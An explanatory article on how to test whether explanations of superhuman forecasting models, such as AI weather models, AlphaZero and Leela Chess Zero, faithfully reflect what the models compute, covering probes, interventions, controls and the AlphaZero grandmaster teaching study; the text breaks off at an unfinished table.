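# How to check that a superhuman forecaster's explanation matches what it computes

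## What it means for an explanation to match a forecast

A forecaster is a person or computer model that uses present information to predict an outcome nobody has yet observed, such as tomorrow's temperature in Leipzig, next quarter's inflation or the chance that a ceasefire will last until June. Physics-based weather models calculate the future state of the atmosphere from equations of motion and heat. Machine-learning models usually start without such equations, and a training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs fit a long record of past cases. A superhuman forecaster is a model whose predictions score better than those of experts or established models on the same questions.

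Scientists hope to learn from such models as well as use them. If a neural network forecasts heatwaves better than meteorologists do, its forecasts may depend on a regularity they have missed, which a good explanation would reveal. A wrong explanation would make a false claim more credible because the model's forecasts are so accurate. Physics-based models carry less of this risk because people built them part by part. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that climate models gained trust because researchers can sometimes trace a success or failure to a specific component. Nobody designed the parts of a typical neural network to represent clouds or soil, so its users have to find out afterwards what its forecasts depend on. Higgs (2026) asks whether the internal logic of AI weather models is physically sensible or "merely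 statistically convenient".

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. If it rains on Monday and Tuesday but not on Wednesday, a forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance every day has squared errors of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.64, for a Brier score of 0.24. This is barely better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% every time. A colleague who gives 80%, 80% and 20% scores 0.04.

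Some questions are easier than others, so forecasters' scores are comparable only on the same questions. Users also want forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that an event with a forecast probability of 30% should happen in 30% of similar situations (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*).

### Where explanations come from

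An explanation of a forecast names one or more drivers, the factors that supposedly account for it. A language model can write a rationale, a passage of reasons to accompany its probability. For models with numerical inputs, attribution methods divide the forecast among the inputs. The simplest methods measure how much the output changes when each input changes by a tiny amount. Higgs points out that weather scientists already run closely related sensitivity calculations on physics-based models. Shapley values, a more elaborate kind of attribution, average an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs.

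Researchers can also search the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, for recognisable concepts. They may use a probe, which is a small classifier that reads one chosen quantity from the activations, or a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Another method is to fit a simple formula to the model's outputs, without examining the activations, and offer the formula as the explanation.

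### Faithful and correct

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model's output depends on, and correct if it describes what the outcome in the world depends on. For example, one model's forecast of tomorrow's high temperature might depend on how dry the soil is. Dry soil does make the air hotter, because less of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water. Another model's forecast might depend on today's electricity demand, which is high in a heatwave because of air conditioning. Since heatwaves tend to last several days, high demand helps predict a hot tomorrow but doesn't cause the heat.

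| | Correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model depends on dry soil. The explanation names dry soil. | The model depends on electricity demand. The explanation names electricity demand. |
| **Not faithful** | The model depends on electricity demand. The explanation names dry soil. | The model depends on dry soil. The explanation names electricity demand. |

The bottom left cell is the most troublesome case, because a meteorologist who reviews that explanation will approve it. Dry soil is a physically sound reason, but it played no part in the forecast. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which covers models that explain their answers to questions about images, likewise counts an objectively correct explanation as unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness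 from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending along with reasons for it, and reasons that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

An explanation in the top right cell can still be useful. Someone who learns that the forecast depends on electricity demand has learned nothing about the atmosphere, but does know when to distrust the model, such as after a sharp rise in electricity prices. People disagree about whether a scientist looking for new knowledge needs a faithful explanation at all, since some treat the explanation purely as a source of hypotheses to test in the world.

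Measuring accuracy doesn't answer either question. A Brier score is calculated only from the forecasts and the outcomes, so replacing the explanation with its opposite wouldn't change the score. A good score also doesn't show that the model has picked up a cause, as the electricity example illustrates.

When a cold front crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, machine-learning models placed the front better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but they did not reproduce its extreme temperature contrast. Schumacher and colleagues, whose study of the event appears in the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), speculate that the good timing reflects the typical, faster speed of fronts in the historical data.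 If they are right, an explanation that attributed the timing to the particular features of this front would be wrong about how the models produced it.

### Two indicators

Suppose yes-or-no indicator A is whether house prices fell last year, and B is whether bank lending fell. A model forecasts a crisis whenever A is yes and ignores B, but the explanation that comes with the model gives B as the reason. In 100 past cases, A and B agreed 95 times.

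To check the explanation, someone writes down the rule "crisis whenever B is yes" and compares it with the model's forecasts. The rule matches 95 of 100 forecasts, but the explanation is wrong about all 100 because B did not influence any of them.

Two checks expose the error. The first is to look at the five cases where the indicators disagreed, because the forecast followed A in all of them. An average over the whole record hides these cases, so someone has to examine them separately. The second is to intervene on the inputs. Changing B from no to yes while holding A fixed leaves the forecast the same, but changing A while holding B fixed moves it. This intervention takes minutes and requires no new information about the world.

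Whether the explanation is correct is a separate question, and changing the model cannot settle it. If crises follow B, the model was right 95 times out of 100, and its explanation is correct but not faithful. If they follow A, the model was right every time, and its explanation is neither correct nor faithful. Both indicators may also be symptoms of some third thing. Only the five cases where A and B disagree can help show which one crises follow, and five is very few. If each of those outcomes were a coin toss, all five would still match A one time in 32.

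### Probes, interventions and controls

To build a probe, researchers run many inputs through the network, record the activations at one layer (one of the network's successive stages), and label each input with the property they care about, such as whether the soil was dry. They then train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If it succeeds on inputs that were not used in training, the information is present at that layer.

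A network can represent information without using it in its forecast. If it receives soil moisture as an input, its early activations will carry soil moisture whether or not anything later depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this among three reasons for caution about probes. The others are that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with its target, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) gives an example from a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. A probe read the partner's expertise best around layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect on the output. Changes began to have an effect near layer 36. This result covers only one model and 28 base conversations, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also found a gap between what a probe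 can read and what affects the output. It changed features that a probe relied on but the model's answer did not, which shifted the probe's reading without changing the model's behaviour.

An intervention deliberately changes an input or an internal activation and records how the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares interventions with probes on a network that counts black shapes in simple images, and shows that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to which activations affect the output. Each intervention copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another image with a different count. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the activations at an object's location with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly at that location, but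 copying the same object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

Interventions can mislead too. Suppose a model forecasts a crisis if either A or B is yes, and both are. Switching off either one alone leaves the forecast unchanged, so someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Real networks contain many redundant pathways, so the same mistake can happen there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this problem, called overdetermination, as a main reason why several incompatible explanations can fit one network. An intervention can also create a combination of inputs that never occurs in practice, and the model's response to it may reveal little about ordinary forecasts.

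A control is the same analysis run where it should find nothing. The salmon in the 2025 paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time, with no correction for the number of comparisons, picked out brain regions that appeared to respond to emotions. The 2025 paper runs a similar test on a language model with random weights. A probe on its activations could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones to some degree, presumably because the activations still carry information about the words in a review and the probe learns from that. Attribution methods have failed similar checks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes 2018 experiments in which many methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave much the same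 picture whether the network was properly trained, had random weights, or had learned from random labels. A method that gives the same results for trained and untrained networks reveals nothing about what the training produced. Passing this test is only weak support for an explanation, because rival explanations of the trained network can all pass it.

### Truth that arrives late

All of these tests examine the model, but whether an explanation is correct depends on the world, and scientists may have to wait to find out for several reasons.

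A forecast for 2040 cannot be scored until 2040, so live tests rely on questions that resolve soon. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of how well AI systems forecast real-world events, adds a new system to its main leaderboard after 50 days, so the system's first ranking can only reflect questions resolved within that time.

It may also be rare. Only a handful of the 73 studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed deal explicitly with record-breaking weather. The largest of those, by Zhang and colleagues, counted 162,751 heat records over land in 2020 alone, but each is a record at one grid point. A single heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points, so the number of independent events is far smaller.

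The first figures may also change, so a forecast that looks right when they are published can look wrong after they are revised. The US government first reported that the economy had shrunk at a rate of 1.4% in the first quarter of 2022. A month later it said 1.5%, and its third estimate was 1.6%. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) found that 99% of the GDP figures in its sample, which starts in 2000, had been revised at least once, as had 58% of the unemployment figures.

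A prospective forecast is recorded before the outcome exists. Researchers who cannot wait for outcomes make retrospective forecasts instead. They take a past date, give the model only what was available then, and compare its output with what happened. The weakness of this method is leakage, where the model gets information in testing that it would not have had in real use. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed leakage happening in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* Their language-model agents, which could search the web, estimated sixteen US economic indicators every hour before the official release. When the researchers kept the agents running for five days after the release, the estimates jumped to the published number.

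In a retrospective test, a language model may have seen the outcome in its training text without the tester knowing. Telling it to ignore what it has seen does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, a synthesis of work by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a study that measured a 52% gap in Brier score when researchers told models to pretend not to know. Revised data can also leak information, because a model trained on today's version of the 2022 figures has numbers that no forecaster had in 2022. Leakage can make explanations unreliable as well as scores, since the model may give sensible reasons about wages and energy prices for a figure that it recalled from memory.

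### Where machine forecasts lead

Weather is the strongest case. Messori and colleagues report that machine-learning models now match or beat physics-based ones on most headline scores, and are mostly better at predicting temperature extremes and the tracks of tropical cyclones. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, beat the leading European ensemble (a set of parallel forecasts that together give probabilities) on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. Physics-based models are still better at predicting the peak intensity of storms and, in most of the published evidence, record-breaking weather.

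Wessel and colleagues dispute the last part for heat. Many earlier comparisons used models that issue a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which inherently mutes extremes. Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles with ensembles over 2022, and found that 39–45% of heat records lay above every member of the European physics-based ensemble, against 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. Their comparison covers only one year and one kind of extreme, but it is fairer than the ones they criticise.

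Results for epidemic forecasting differ between retrospective and live tests. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports an average error score of 26 on US COVID-19 hospital admissions in a retrospective test, against 29 for the official combination of expert models. In the live US influenza challenge of 2023–24, the model described in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) came 24th of 27. The two tests involved different systems and diseases, so this contrast alone is weak evidence that live testing made the difference.

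AI models and professional economists forecast the economy about equally well. In a six-month live test by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5, now an old model, tied with the consensus of professional economists. *Deep-π* (2026) found that a neural network predicted the rise of US inflation in 2021–2023 much more accurately than professional forecasters, who were better at predicting the fall. *LGB+* (2026) likewise reports that professionals have an edge when policy shifts change how the economy behaves.

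On questions about world events, the best AI forecasters are about level with the best people, but not yet superhuman. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline dates from 2024, a limitation the institute acknowledges. A contest against live human forecasters avoids that problem. In one such contest, reported in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though professionals took the top four individual places.

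## AlphaZero: chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained to play chess entirely through games against itself. Its neural network started out as random numbers, and the program came to beat the best human players and the previous generation of chess engines. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible next move and a forecast of the game's result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses the network to explore continuations, and the program plays the move the search ranks highest.

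People have studied chess for centuries, so a program that plays better than all of them may depend on ideas they have missed. If so, a grandmaster might be able to learn them.

### Human concepts in the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first searched the network for concepts that chess players already use. They wrote each concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. One function, for example, returns 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They programmed 116 concepts themselves and took others, including king safety and piece mobility, from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine. They trained linear probes, which predict the number from a weighted sum of the network's activations, on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They fitted a separate probe at every layer of many versions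 of the network saved during training.

As controls, the researchers also fitted probes to the raw position, to an untrained network and to random labels. Probes fitted to random labels scored zero everywhere. For many concepts, probes did well on the trained network but poorly on the raw position and the untrained network, so training had made the information easier to read. Accuracy typically began to climb after about 32,000 training steps, and across the layers it typically levelled off halfway through the network.

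McGrath and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence shows correlation, not causation. For example, probes could read "imbalance", a Stockfish measure that compares the two sides' mix of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs. When the researchers fitted a formula to predict AlphaZero's forecasts from six Stockfish concepts, imbalance received a weight of almost zero. The network seems to represent imbalance without using it much.

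Most of what they found in AlphaZero's later layers remained unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in another chess network, whose early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, accuracy falls to 50–65%. The deeper layers may partly be looking ahead, which researchers have studied in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They may also encode concepts for which chess players have no word.

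### From a search tree to a vector

A probe needs labelled examples, but people can't label examples of a concept they don't have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using AlphaZero's own choices as the labels.

The researchers started from positions in AlphaZero's games where the network and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves. The two versions were 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 61%. The difference between them must have emerged late in training, so the researchers expected it to be complex.

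For each position, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search to find the chosen line, which is the sequence of moves by both sides that the search rates best. They paired it with rejected lines, some of which diverge at the first move and others later. They dropped any pair whose two lines the search rated about equally, because the choice may have been arbitrary. After every move on every line, they recorded the network's activations at one layer.

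A concept, in this method, is a vector *v* with one weight for each activation in the layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a position's score on the concept, written *v* · *z*. The researchers look for the *v* that solves this problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) for every *t* ≤ *T* and every *j* ≤ *T* − 5

*z*⁺(*t*) stands for the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) for the activations at the same depth on a rejected line that branches off at step *j*, and *T* for the length of the line. The constraints require the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. The quantity ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping it small drives most weights to zero, so the concept involves few activations.

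Suppose a layer has only two activations, with values (3, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 4) on the rejected one. The weights (1, 0) satisfy the constraint, since 3 is more than 2, and give the second activation no weight. The weights (0, 0) also satisfy it, so a working version has to exclude them, for instance by requiring a minimum gap. For plans that succeed by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

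Finding a vector that fits proves little by itself. Each of the two layers the researchers used has 16,384 activations, and a few lines of play supply far fewer constraints than that, so some vector will almost always fit. The researchers expected many of their vectors to represent known ideas or to apply to only one position, and they used two filters to remove them.

### Teachable and new

The first filter, teachability, tests whether a weaker player can learn from the concept. For each vector, the researchers searched for other positions where the same inequalities hold, which they call prototypes. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network's top move on fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. They trained it to copy the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, which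 the paper attributes to the 20% threshold for choosing a student.

A student might improve after any lesson from a much stronger player, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on prototypes improved more than these students, both on new prototypes and on random positions. Their larger improvement on random positions means that some of what they learned from the prototypes was not specific to the concept, perhaps because prototypes are more instructive than the average position.

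The second filter is novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted basis vectors, the main directions in which the activations vary. They did the same with AlphaZero's games. Then they rebuilt each concept vector as closely as possible from *k* human basis vectors, and again from *k* of AlphaZero's:

novelty = (squared error with human basis vectors) − (squared error with AlphaZero's basis vectors)

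They kept a concept only if this was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the vector better than human games do. It doesn't show that no grandmaster knows the idea, because a player may know it and rarely get to use it. The score could also be positive because AlphaZero's network learned from games of its own kind and represents them in more detail than human games. Schut and colleagues accept that a concept they call new may be a new combination of familiar ones.

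Neither filter tests whether a vector influences AlphaZero's own moves. The direct test is to strengthen the concept in the activations and see whether its moves change. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), includes such an "amplification" test, but only for human-labelled concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of positions sorted by strategic theme. It reports no such test for the new concepts that the grandmasters studied.

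### The grandmaster study

All four players held or had held world titles. The chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik also co-wrote the 2022 paper by McGrath and colleagues, so at least one of the players had analysed AlphaZero's games before.

Each player worked through three phases. In the first, they had two hours for 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. For each puzzle, they chose a move and wrote down their thinking. In the second, they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles. In the third, they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. Every player had a different set of concepts,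 and the study used 13 concepts in all.

According to the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues, an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the reasoning behind it was right.

| Player | Before | After | Chance of doing at least this well after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 21% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 33% |
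| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 44% |

The last column, calculated from the counts, shows how often the later phase would have at least as many solved puzzles as it did if the player's total were divided at random between the two phases. Only player 1's gain would be unlikely by chance. Player 4 solved one more puzzle than before, and even that result is slightly unclear. The 2025 paper reports 7 of 15, but the gain it gives, 6 percentage points from 38% to 44%, fits 7 of 16.

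The combined result is stronger. The players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, and by the same calculation, chance would produce a change that large about 2% of the time. Schut and colleagues average over concepts instead. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They report a standard error of 0.12, which measures the uncertainty in that average.

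That figure looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and even the least spread-out set of changes that fits these counts has a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figure. The players probably did get better at these puzzles, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears in the paper.

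### The bishop that moves twice

One puzzle comes from the ninth move of a game. The grandmaster, playing White, chose to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5, where it tempts Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, and the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that one Black pawn is a square further forward.

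In AlphaZero's main line, the two sides then exchange knights and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black moves another knight, which opens a bishop's line of attack on the queen. White takes the knight instead of moving the queen. Black's bishop captures the queen, and White captures the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up nine points of material for six. But White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would have a lost position if that pawn were on h7.

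The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it, but the concept is harder to describe. In another puzzle for the same vector, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. Their best description, which would fit a lot of good chess, is that the concept involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces.

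They also graphed how this vector relates to concepts that people have named, and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. The only explanation they gave the players was a set of examples, without the graph or the description.

### What the players may have learned

The student networks had a comparison group that studied random positions. Neither version of the paper describes a comparison group for the players, so their improvement could have other causes.

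An hour with AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the grandmasters that the answer to these puzzles tends to be an odd-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, which they call priming, and reply that top players search for non-obvious ideas anyway. Their reply is reasonable, but prototypes of one concept also improved the student networks' play on random positions, which gives some cause for doubt. Schut and colleagues also mention that the puzzles differed in difficulty, and with only four per concept in each phase, random assignment would not reliably even out these differences.

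*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison that the grandmaster study lacks. It measures an explanation's effect as the average score of people who studied it minus the average score of similar people who studied only examples. This follows the computer scientist Donald Michie's criterion that a machine's explanations must improve people's performance. In the trial, people learned to find faults in electrical circuits. Explanations written with the help of language models gave no advantage over studying examples alone, even though other language models had rated them above hand-crafted ones. Concise explanations by experts helped only the learners who were already doing better at the start.

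The researchers could have run a control without recruiting more world champions, who are scarce. Each player studied only three or four of the 13 concepts, so both tests could have included puzzles from the others. If scores on those puzzles had risen just as much, the players would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style of play rather than the particular concepts.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether a missing concept was the problem. It suggests that strong players often know an idea and notice that it might apply, but reject the move because they overlook something later in the line. The bishop puzzle fits this account well. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, as Schut and colleagues agree. The hard part is foreseeing a queen sacrifice four moves later and judging the outcome correctly. AlphaZero may find the move because it calculates better, in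 which case there would be little to teach.

The scoring can also deny players credit for sound moves. The preprint discusses one such puzzle, in which the position was drawn and many moves were viable. Another problem is that AlphaZero's move choices can differ between training runs. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and looked at a position in the Ruy Lopez opening where many experts consider two replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly favored the alternative. A player who learns to match one network's moves may therefore be learning some of its quirks along with good chess.

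Finally, every test puzzle came from a position where the concept applied, so a player who had learned to use it everywhere would have lost no points. Press and Golubev (2026) avoid this problem in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, which tests explanations from language models. They give a model a few positions that follow a good move and a few that follow a weaker one, and ask it for a rule, written as a short computer program, that is true of the first group and false of the second. They then run the rule on new positions. Some of these are near misses, reached by a line that begins like the good one but includes a later mistake that loses the advantage.

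In one of their examples, the rule "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the original groups but is also true of a near miss. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy across the good positions, the weaker positions and the near misses. Eight language models averaged between 3% and 17% when the researchers only asked them for rules. The averages rose to between 17% and 30% when each model first built a library of rules that it had tested on 200,000 other positions. For the grandmasters, a near miss would have been a position that looks much like the bishop puzzle, except that provoking the pawn achieves nothing.

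### Learning a concept and explaining AlphaZero

A larger study with a comparison group could confirm that people learn useful chess from AlphaZero through these puzzles, but it would not show that the vector faithfully explains AlphaZero's choices. The players saw AlphaZero's moves, which are good regardless of what produced them, and the vector only determined which puzzles were grouped together.

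Schut and colleagues would reply that they set out to test something else. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that another player, human or machine, can use to solve a task, so successful teaching is direct evidence that they have found one. That standard is sensible for someone who wants better chess players. It judges an explanation by its usefulness, much as a scientist who only wants hypotheses would.

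But the paper also claims that the vector motivates AlphaZero's plan in each prototype. The evidence is that the chosen line scores higher on the vector than the rejected lines. This is a correlation, like the one between house prices and bank lending in the example of the two indicators, and many other vectors would show it too. The paper acknowledges much of this. It says that, mathematically, AlphaZero chooses a line because it has the highest estimated value at each move, and that there may be many conceptual explanations for the same choice. It also says that concept-based methods have known limitations, including the difficulty of establishing causal links.

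An amplification test on the new vectors would address the question directly. Researchers could weaken the vector behind the bishop puzzle and check whether the network still chooses the move to g5, then repeat the test with a random vector of the same size as a control. They would need to run both tests with and without the tree search, because the search might recover the move even if the altered network alone would not choose it. Researchers could do this without grandmasters, but they would need access to AlphaZero, whose code and games are proprietary. Outsiders can repeat the human half of the study because all the puzzles are public.

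### Why chess is an easy case

Explanations are much easier to check for correctness in chess than in most other fields. The rules are complete and exact, so an engine can test a move immediately by searching deeper. Stockfish 18, the highest-rated engine, evaluates millions of positions a second. It can't search to the end of the game from most positions, so its evaluations are estimates, but they are far better than any human's.

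Researchers can also change only one detail of a position. To test the claim that the pawn on h6 makes the queen sacrifice work, they can put the pawn back on h7 and run the engine again to see whether the sacrifice still works.

To test whether their scores measure real chess knowledge, Press and Golubev built simple position evaluators from sets of ten rules and compared the evaluators' moves with Stockfish's. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66). Human approval was a weaker guide, as fifteen titled players preferred the higher-scoring of two explanations 61% of the time (95% confidence interval 50% to 72%). Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well an explanation separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

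## Leela Chess Zero: a real mechanism that does not decide the move

Schut and colleagues did not test whether their new concept vectors affect AlphaZero's moves. Outsiders can run such tests on Leela Chess Zero because its developers publish its networks. The studies below examine one of these networks, a 15-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has a separate set of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what it computes about one square and leave the rest alone.

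Leela's network has the same two outputs as AlphaZero's, and both engines add a tree search. Most of the experiments leave out the search and treat the move with the highest probability as the network's choice.

A strong human player solves a tactical problem by working out what happens a few moves later. The network might compute something similar, called look-ahead, or it might rely on rules of thumb about what good moves look like. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that it uses look-ahead in at least some positions.

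### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. They discarded those that a much smaller network could solve, which might need only rules of thumb, and those that Leela failed, leaving about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each side's moves separately, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its output before the knight has moved.

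To test this, they made a second version of each puzzle with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They picked changes that spoiled the winning move according to Leela but hardly affected the smaller network. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing its activations at one square and one layer with those from the altered version. They measured the effect on the log-odds of the correct move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability.

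At layer 10, a swap on the third move's destination square lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, the researchers excluded that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, then found the most influential remaining square in each puzzle. A swap there lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

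They also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Leela is a transformer, and its attention heads are components that copy information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links. One head in layer 12 often copied information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. When the researchers set that single link to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero together had a much smaller effect.

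A probe on the activations after layer 12 identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

The results depend on the type of puzzle. In 83% of the puzzles, the first two moves end on the same square, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the rest, the effects are weaker, and the link in layer 12 matters less than the head's other links combined.

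*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves and found that the effects weaken with distance. A probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one on an untrained network. Cruz also examined about 600 positions in which the network's choice was close between two first moves. Disturbing the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other, as expected if the network compares the two. Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The head in layer 12 carried information back along the best line even in puzzles where Leela chose a different move.

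### Reading a move from every layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, last revised in November 2026) studies such failures with the logit lens, a technique that reads a choice of move from each layer. The layers are numbered 0 to 14, and each one adds a contribution to a running set of activations and rescales the result. To find the leading move after layer 9, for example, the researchers set the contributions of layers 10 to 14 to zero, kept those layers' rescaling, and passed the activations to the stage that normally produces the move probabilities.

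The readings could have been meaningless, because the output stage was trained on activations from the final layer. To test them, the researchers ran chess games between the readings. The reading from the input was rated 351, rising to 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after layer 13, while the complete network was rated 2,268. The early readings therefore produce weak but recognisable chess. A decoder trained to reproduce the final output might have given smoother readings, but its training would have penalised the disagreements between layers that the researchers wanted to find.

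They call a position a forgotten puzzle if the correct first move ranks first after some earlier layer but not in the output. Using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They included a puzzle only if the network found the rest of the solution once someone had played the first move. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network instead chose a quiet move, which neither captures a piece nor gives check.

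### A checkmate that disappears

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by first capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. These are the probabilities of that capture:

| Reading | Probability of the capture on f1 |
|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 46% |
| After layer 11 | 60% |
| After layer 12 | 88% |
| After layer 13 | 31% |
| Final output | 5.8% |

The 46% after layer 0 probably reflects a general bias towards captures rather than look-ahead, since three other captures by the queen share nearly all the remaining probability. The jump after layer 12 is better evidence of look-ahead, because that layer contains the link that carries information back from the third move. Yet the network's final choice, with a probability of 37%, is to retreat the queen to c8, which Stockfish rates as leaving Black nearly five pawns behind.

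Sandmann and colleagues then disabled the link in layer 12, and the capture's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead was thus still raising the capture's probability, but not enough for the network to choose it. Someone who explained the queen's retreat by saying that the network looks ahead would be citing a real mechanism that affected the output, but one that favoured the capture.

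In the puzzle position, the network forecasts a 96% chance that Black will lose. When rerun after the capture, it forecasts a 99.8% chance that Black will win. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the forecast is better for the side making the move after the correct move than after the one the network chose.

The 97.0% comes from running the network on positions one move later, so it does not show that the network forecast a win in the puzzle position and played something else. On the forgotten puzzles themselves, the network forecasts a win with an average probability of 21.6% and a loss with 36.3%. Its two outputs therefore agree when given the same position, and both miss the win.

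### Present, active and decisive

The word "mechanism" can cover three claims of increasing strength, each of which needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Meaning | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
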